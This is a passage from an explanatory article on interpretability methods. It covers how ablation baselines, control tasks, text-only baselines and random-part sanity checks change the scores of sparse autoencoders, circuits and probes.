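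Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do better. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss. Resampling amounts to averaging the losses of many constants, one for each activation drawn, and this average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

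A score above 0% on the optimal scale therefore shows that the reconstruction depends on the input. On the mean scale, a reconstruction can score above 0% without using the input. In the invented example, the best constant would recover 50% of the loss on that scale.

Researchers have no formula for the best constant, so they search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the vector by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on separate validation data every 50 steps and stops early if the loss no longer improves. The search may miss the best constant. If it does, the ablation raises the loss somewhat more than the best constant would, which makes the tool's score somewhat too high.

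A simple calculation gives a limit when the tool replaces the entire residual stream. If every position receives the same constant, the later layers have nothing to tell one position from another and must make the same prediction everywhere. The best single prediction is the overall frequency of each token, and its loss is easy to compute from token counts. No such constant can have a lower loss. Using this value as the ablated loss thus gives a conservative score without any search. (The limit does not apply to the invented example, where the rest of the residual stream still carries information about the text.)

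### Ablations compared on the same model

Li and Janson compared the ablations in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct continuation is "John". They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this ablation's damage (median) | Rank correlation with changing the names |
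|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. Most of the damage from zero and mean ablation was therefore spoofing. The last column compares how each method ranks the components with the ranking from a more targeted ablation, which takes the activation from the same prompt with different names. This keeps the sentence structure intact, so it should cause little spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking was the most similar to the targeted one, and zero ablation's was the least similar.

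Zero ablation is sometimes less damaging. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the values of randomly chosen attention neurons, which are individual numbers inside the attention heads. The table gives the loss of Mistral 7B after they ablated half of its attention neurons.

| Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.89 |
| Each neuron's most common value | 2.35 |
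| Mean | 2.43 |
| Zero | 2.49 |
| Values from random characters, random tokens or generated text | 4.52 to 5.88 |

Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, so replacing them with zero is nearly the same as replacing them with their mean. On the zero-ablation scale, the mean would recover only 10% of the loss, compared with 50% in the invented example. Resampling gives higher scores here. With generated text as the ablation, a tool that output only zeros would recover 85%.

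Most of this resampling used text unlike anything the model normally sees, so it is harsher than resampling from other ordinary inputs. The ranking of ablations by damage also varied between models. In an image model, zero, mean and most-common-value ablation did not differ significantly. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of the neurons in the language model RoBERTa, replacing activations with values from random tokens did the least damage. An ablation that was mild in one model may therefore not be mild in another.

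The choice of baseline can also change which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they ablated each one. On GPT-2, with zero ablation, only 5.5% of the top 50 features had a close counterpart in another training run. Replacing each feature's activation with random draws from its usual values gave 4%, but resampling only at tokens where the feature was active gave 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, the same restricted resampling raised the share only from 10% to 27.5%. So the finding that the most important features rarely recur depends heavily on the ablation method in GPT-2, but much less in Pythia.

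Setting an SAE feature to zero can cause spoofing, even though zero is a normal value because most features are inactive at any given token. Several features may partly cancel each other out, and zeroing one leaves the others unbalanced.

### Raw loss, KL divergence and equivalent compute

Zero ablation remains the usual baseline for SAEs. *SAEBench* uses it to define loss recovered, so papers that evaluate with the benchmark use it too. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the mean as the baseline for explained variance but zeros for loss recovered. An SAE that had learned only the mean would score 0 on explained variance and could score well above 0 on loss recovered.

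Gao and colleagues object that setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score well. With this baseline, their largest SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They prefer this equivalent-compute measure because it expresses the damage as lost training. It requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have.

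The increase in loss, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost, is easier to report. They used it to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs that leave the dominant direction of the activations unchanged and reconstruct only the rest. The modified SAEs reduced the splice cost by up to 44%. This comparison needs no ablation, since both SAEs are in the same model at the same layer. But the raw increase doesn't show how much the network depends on that layer.

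Loss has another weakness, because it considers only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose that the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the first one is correct. With the reconstruction in place, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss is 0.69 both times, although the model now has a different second choice. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

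KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the original probability of a token and q its probability with the reconstruction. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 0.42 in this example.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both loss recovery and a KL score for several kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. All but one kind achieved full loss recovery, meaning the loss with the reconstruction was no higher than the clean loss. Their KL scores were still only about 0.96, so the reconstructions changed the model's predictions. The KL score is one minus the ratio of the divergence caused by the SAE to the divergence caused by zero ablation. It captures changes across the whole predicted distribution, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, but it still uses zero ablation as a generous baseline.

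The ratio of two SAEs' shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 doesn't depend on the ablation baseline. In repeated runs, Jin and colleagues' own SAE had a KL score of 0.9628, and the lowest-scoring alternative had 0.9597. The shortfalls are 0.0372 and 0.0403, so the better SAE caused about 8% less divergence. The ablation's divergence is the denominator of both shortfalls, so it cancels in their ratio.

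None of these measures shows that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random parts did only modestly worse on loss and KL divergence.

### Compare the error with a random error of the same size

A reconstruction may also do more damage than its distance from the original would suggest. Wes Gurnee proposed a test for this in 2024. Let x be the activation and r its reconstruction. The researcher moves x in a random direction by the length of the reconstruction error, ‖r − x‖, then runs the rest of the network on both r and the randomly moved activation and compares the KL divergences they cause.

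In GPT-2 small, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, which seemed to show that something was badly wrong with the SAEs.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue that the random errors were too mild. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the random errors were spread evenly over all directions. Much of each random error could therefore fall along directions that the network barely uses.

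They tried two more realistic kinds of error. One was the difference between two unrelated real activations, rescaled to the length of the SAE's error. The other was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They avoided moving x straight towards another activation because this also subtracts part of x, and they found that this subtraction has an unusually large effect.

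With these baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, they produced nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baselines don't fully explain the effect of the SAE errors.

The covariance-matched baseline made SAE errors look less bad, but it also weakened a result in favour of SAEs. Moving an activation along an SAE feature's direction always changed the predictions more than moving it in a uniformly random direction. Compared with the covariance-matched directions, some SAE features had more effect and others had less, depending on the kind of SAE and how many features were active at once.

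SAE errors are not random, even if they do a typical amount of damage. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. A normal result on the equal-size test means that the errors are about as harmful as realistic errors of that length, but the SAE may still have missed more than noise.

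A large reconstruction error doesn't always hurt the network's predictions much. Some SAEs learn to preserve those predictions rather than the activation, and Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs tend to have large squared errors but low KL divergence. Such an SAE could have a poor FVE and a good loss recovered, so it makes sense to report both.

### Circuit scores depend on the ablation too

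A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly performs a particular task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. They call the result faithfulness, a reconstruction score in which the circuit replaces the full network.

The best-known circuit performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. "Interpretability in the Wild" scored it by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. The paper replaced activations outside the circuit with their means over similar prompts with unrelated names, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

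Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole parts rather than single connections. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole parts. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and computing the mean from more prompts raised them. Some combinations of these choices gave the circuit a score above 100%, and others gave it a score below 0%.

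One combination matches the discoverers' description of the circuit most closely, because it ablates individual connections at specific token positions. Its median score was well above 100%, which means that the circuit usually preferred the correct name more strongly than the full network did. The circuit is therefore not a faithful copy of the network, but a reader who saw only the 87% would not suspect this.

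The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are computed. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Scores for single IOI prompts varied far more, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit may match the full model on average without matching it on most prompts.

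The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny hand-built network that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its value is resampled from another input, because this information doesn't change, but it seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

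An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this network. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the study compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit that is correct under resample ablation, and let all three algorithms work on individual connections. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

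Li and Janson offer optimal ablation as a way to settle such disagreements. With 1,000 connections, their best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less damage than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation. The circuit that researchers had found by hand also looked much better under optimal ablation. An automatic search could reduce its damage by only 29% without adding connections, while under the other ablations, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less damage than it did.

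Li and Janson see this as evidence for their method, since careful manual work should have found the important parts. The argument is reasonable but assumes that the hand-made circuit is roughly right. Fitting the constants to the task can also inflate a circuit's score. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, and the constants outside the circuit can encode that, so the circuit may score well partly because of information it doesn't supply.

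Comparing circuits with random ones avoids some of these difficulties. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scored 75 circuits with resample ablation and compared each with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. All 75 ranked above their random counterparts. Since the circuits and the random sets were scored with the same ablation, its harshness can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because a random set of connections is easy to outscore.

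### The case for keeping zero ablation

Zero ablation requires no dataset and no search, so two laboratories can reproduce each other's baseline exactly. Most published SAE scores use it, and a new SAE needs a score comparable to those. Changing the baseline also wouldn't change the ranking of SAEs tested on the same texts at the same layer of the same model. The clean and ablated losses are the same for all of them, so the SAE with the lowest loss always has the highest score.

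The percentages are still misleading. Suppose a second SAE in the invented example has a loss of 3.25 instead of 3.5. It adds half as much loss as the first, but it scores 97% instead of 94% on the zero-ablation scale. With the best constant as the baseline, it scores 88% instead of 75%. Comparisons between layers or models are even less reliable because zero ablation may increase the loss much more in some layers or models than in others, so a higher score may reflect greater sensitivity to ablation instead of a better SAE.

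A stronger argument for zero ablation is that the average activation may be part of what the researcher wants to explain. For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the network produce a name at all. They recommend mean ablation if the circuit should only cover choosing the right name, because mean ablation leaves the shared name-producing mechanism in place.

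This is a good reason to use zero ablation for some circuits, but it doesn't make a high score evidence that an SAE captures the particular input. Zero ablation also does more than remove the average, because some of the damage comes from pushing later layers outside their normal range. Researchers who need the zero-ablation score for comparison can publish the losses behind it, along with the losses under mean and optimal ablation. Readers can then calculate the score against whichever baseline fits their question, which they can't do from a figure such as 98.2% alone.

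## Test a probe with control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can reach high accuracy in two ways. The activation may make the labelled property easy to read, for instance if nouns lie on one side of a plane and verbs on the other. Or the activation may reveal only which word is present, and the probe itself may have learned from its examples that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

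A probe's constant baseline, which always predicts the most common label, can't separate these cases because both probes beat it easily. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore added a second task that the probe could solve only by learning which label goes with which word.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 grammatical tags. The activations came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The procedure has five steps:

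1. Train the probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, to keep the mix of labels similar.
3. Relabel the corpus. Every occurrence of "dog" gets the tag drawn for "dog", whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on the same held-out sentences.
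5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with the network's training, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Even a probe that memorises perfectly scores slightly below 100%, because it can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its own training data.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
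|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowers the score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the control task, which suggests that most of the capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help here. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did.

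A small example shows what the subtraction measures. Suppose the test set has ten words. "Dog" occurs three times as a noun, "eat" three times as a verb, and "love" twice as a noun and twice as a verb. The control task happens to assign "verb" to "dog" and "eat", and "noun" to "love". One probe receives only the word's identity, and the other receives only whether the word is a noun or a verb in its sentence.

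| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the word | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −20 points |
| Sees only noun or verb | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +40 points |

The first probe has to give "love" the same tag every time, so it gets two of the four wrong. On the control task it gets everything right, because no word is ambiguous there. The second probe can't distinguish "dog" from "love" used as a noun. Three of the five nouns and three of the five verbs now have the label "verb", so it scores best by answering "verb" every time.

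Negative selectivity also occurs in practice. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave every word type one of three arbitrary rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

When the data isn't words, the researcher has to decide what else the probe might memorise. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether this produced the correct answer, and trained probes to predict the label. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is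 the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A probe might do well by recognising how far along the reasoning is, so their control assigns random labels by position in the chain. Selectivity within positions was 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so most of the margin above 0.5 remains after the control.

### Why shuffling every example is a different test

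Many recent papers shuffle the labels separately for every example. "Dog" may then be labelled a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so nothing in the training set helps to predict a held-out label. Even a large probe that memorises the whole training set still performs at chance on the test set. If three labels are equally common, the expected test accuracy is one third for any probe, so it can't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

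*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test probes that sort a model's "evidence state" into three classes. Across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and 0.33 to 0.34 with shuffled ones. This rules out some mistakes, such as scoring the probe on its own training examples. But a probe that had only learned which words go with which class would also pass this test.

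Papers also use the same name for both tests. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for its control task but gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D. If each question occurs only once, no probe can beat 25% on average on new questions, so the reported selectivity is accuracy minus chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise describes control tasks as random labels for inputs, without mentioning word types.

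A shuffle can help find the right chance level if it preserves the structure that the probe could exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small networks on tasks such as keeping track of nested brackets. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so each label stays at its original position. On the bracket task, the control probes averaged an accuracy of about 0.242, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 1.000.

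### Should a probe be weak?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of choosing probes for their selectivity. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between the activation R and the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of H(T | R), and a deliberately weak probe gives a worse one. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words. By contrast, the ideal solver for the control task is a lookup table that has learned nothing else.

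They proposed control functions as an alternative. The researcher keeps the real labels and replaces the activation with something simpler that could be computed from it, c(R), such as a fixed vector for the word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The gain is

H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Fixed fastText word vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, the gain was zero or slightly negative. A true gain can't be negative, because the word is recoverable from BERT's activation, so the negative results must come from imperfect probes. For naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT had a gain in every language, and the largest was 12% in English.

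Control functions fill a gap left by control tasks, which show how well a probe could memorise arbitrary tags but not how many of the real tags can be predicted from the word alone. For part of speech, most tags can be predicted this way.

However, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the argument for using the strongest possible probe. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT. A network can still make information easier to use, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to find without adding information. Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define this ease of extraction but didn't attempt a definition themselves.

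Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction in the same terms. They write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where the KL term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has come close to the ideal predictor, so there really are two sources.

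Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error and favour the same probes. Their evidence that the two favour the same probes is thin. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but that correlation is also very weak.

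### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure ease. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both of them train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With K possible labels and a first block of size t, the total is

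length = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

where the sum runs over the later labels and p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct one.

With 1,000 binary labels, the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the labels are arbitrary and the probe gives each correct label a probability of only 0.55, the total is 876 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all the data, but the second has a longer code length because it learned more slowly.

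Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code length, real tags | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, so a probe on the embeddings is like the probe in the small example that sees only the word, and it too is more accurate on the control task. The code is still much longer for the control task, because the probe has to learn each arbitrary tag separately. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Eight were more accurate on the control task, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

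Code length thus removes most of the dependence on probe size, but it doesn't show where the regularity comes from. The embeddings contain no information about the surrounding sentence, yet they compress the real tags to about a thirtieth of their uncompressed length. Information about the word itself could therefore account for much of the compression at a later layer.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the embeddings' score from the activation's score can hide information that the activation adds. In the ten-word example, suppose an activation marks each "love" as a noun or a verb and contains nothing about "dog" or "eat". A probe on this activation gets all four cases of "love" right and half of the other six by guessing, so it scores 7. A probe on the word alone scores 8. The difference is −10 points, even though the activation shows whether each "love" is a noun or a verb and the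 word alone does not.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the word embedding joined to the activation, and the other the embedding joined to a vector of zeros. The score is the difference between the two probes' results. In the example, the probe given both the word and the activation gets 10 of 10, so the activation adds 20 points.

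Conditional probing helped explain a puzzling result from 2019. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the word was easier to identify from the first layer, which would help the probe with both the real tags and the control task. Subtracting the embeddings' score gave 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse part-of-speech tags for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer stayed ahead, but half of its lead had come from information already in the embeddings. The second layer's higher selectivity therefore did not show that it represented part of speech better.

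The result still depends on the baseline. If the baseline describes the text too poorly, the result will attribute information to the activation that a better description would have supplied. The method also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds.

### Recent probes against the text alone

Probes for safety-relevant properties usually classify whole texts, so the natural baseline is a classifier given the same text but no activations. A common choice uses TF-IDF, which counts words or short phrases and gives more weight to those found in few texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs such a classifier alongside shuffled labels and a random projection, which compresses each activation to 64 numbers. The projection keeps some of the original information, so it isn't a chance baseline.

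The text alone is often enough to predict the label a probe is trained on. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected toxic texts and jailbreaks with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognise sycophantic answers, and the probes beat TF-IDF by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. But TF-IDF scored 0.97 on Gemma's factual answers, so no probe could have beaten it by more than 0.03 there. When the baseline is this close to the maximum score, a small margin is weak evidence either way, and a harder test set is more informative.

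*Structured but Silent* (2026) built such a set from 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. Probes identified the capabilities each query requires with 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers, one of which used modern sentence embeddings. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe for high-stakes conversations also did significantly better on the evaluation datasets than a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same synthetic data.

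Probes for harmful requests lost much more. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained such probes on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and got AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on five models. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack.

| Classifier | Broad test set | Pairs on the same topic |
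|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Text-only classifiers | 0.976 to 0.987 | 0.535 to 0.567 |

The near-perfect scores evidently depended heavily on topic and vocabulary. The activations also contained other information, since the text-only classifiers fell almost to chance, but not enough for a usable filter. With the threshold from the broad data, the Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Probes trained on matched pairs could separate the two kinds of request, but had no measurable advantage over text features.

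Truth probes have similar problems. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) classified answers from TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations. The classifier was given only the answers, not the questions, and was right 68.9% of the time. A probe tested on these answers could get part of its score from their style.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a fault that neither random labels nor a text-only classifier would reveal. The model knows a secret bit and has to report it truthfully to an ally but reversed to a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are identical in every example, so the probe could be tracking either. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer scores below 0.5 as a truth detector.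 The information about the truth was still there, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000.

A weak text baseline can also make a probe look better than it should. In a study of 25 language models, probes separated sentences about pain from control sentences with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00, while the best keyword baseline got 0.73. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which record the words each word tends to occur with. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words gave 0.85 to 0.88, which closed about half of the gap between the keyword baseline and the probes. Word vectors also separated twelve emotions, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories written under instructions never to name the emotion.

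### Holding out whole groups

Barenholtz also retested a well-known 2024 result that a linear probe on Llama-2 can recover a place's location from its name. The score is R², which is the FVE of a predicted label. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average.

| Predictor | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries |
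|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 |

The last row is a group-mean baseline. Predicting location from the country alone would score higher than Llama, so an R² of 0.88 doesn't by itself show that Llama contains a map. Llama does encode some information about where places lie within a country, but this contributes little to its score. Much of its lead over GloVe also comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Vectors trained on the Wikipedia article for each place scored 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama on the same places.

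The usual random split puts places from every country in both the training set and the test set. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, R² was negative for every representation, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. Holding out whole periods gave a milder result for historical figures' death years. Llama's R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19, and the R² for word vectors fell below zero.

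Leaving a whole continent out of the data used to fit a probe is a severe test, and failing it doesn't prove that the model has no map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that language models represent geography as a curved sheet. A linear probe fitted to one part of that sheet could easily miss the rest. The paper also proves, for simple word-embedding models, that such shapes can arise from word statistics, which supports Barenholtz's choice of baseline.

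Less drastic splits test for memorisation without random labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the letters in a word, and no word in its test set occurs in the training set, so a probe that had memorised the count for each word would have to guess. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question on the same side of the split and also tested their probes on different tasks. For Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 on tasks that needed the same type of reasoning and to 0.65 on tasks that needed other types.

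*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) uses a probe to read an object's position from a network that models a simulated environment. The probe's R² was 0.998 when single moments were split at random, so that neighbouring moments could land in both the training and test sets. It barely changed, to between 0.9975 and 0.9979, when whole trajectories were held out. The probe had therefore not memorised particular trajectories. However, the held-out trajectories presumably crossed much the same space as the training ones, so this test is far easier than predicting the coordinates of an unseen continent.

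## Compare a trained autoencoder with one whose parts are random

Researchers hope that each vector in an SAE's dictionary corresponds to a feature the network uses. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, because vectors from a large dictionary can be combined in many ways to build the same activation. To check how much a score depends on the learned vectors, researchers can fix part of the SAE at random values, train the rest as usual and compute the score again. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data with known features.

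### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and average number of active vectors. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with the closest dictionary vector was above 0.8. With a random dictionary, the closest vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.35.

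The SAEs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active vectors. TopK keeps the same number for every activation, BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each vector. Matryoshka SAEs also require smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet explained 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where the most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9% and explained about 71% of the variance.

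These SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which makes the 7% to 9% less surprising. With the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of occurrences. The version with equal frequencies is better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require the true features, since 3 features there account for only 0.1% of occurrences.

Even a random dictionary can fit such data if it has enough vectors. In 100 dimensions, subtracting the best match among 3,200 random vectors removes about 12% of an activation's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, so a search that picks one vector at a time could explain roughly 90% of the variance without any true features. An SAE's encoder can't search this way because it has to choose all the vectors in one step.

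Explained variance may still be useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four kinds of SAE, at two sparsity levels each, on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. Explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, and the average best cosine with the true features ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The two measures ranked the eight SAEs in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. However, an SAE with an explained variance of 0.89 had an average best cosine of only 0.50.

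*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar failure with 256 true features. Reconstruction errors were low, but with a strict cosine threshold of 0.95, the SAEs matched at most 3.6% of the features on average in every setting. With a threshold of 0.90, the SAEs in one of the better settings matched an average of 23 features, or 9%.

### Three partly random autoencoders

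Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a fixed random direction. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors can learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

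They trained these autoencoders on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries 32 times the activation dimension. They measured explained variance and ran three tests of the features.

In the automated interpretability test, a language model describes a feature from up to 15 texts that activate it strongly. Another instance of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

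Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

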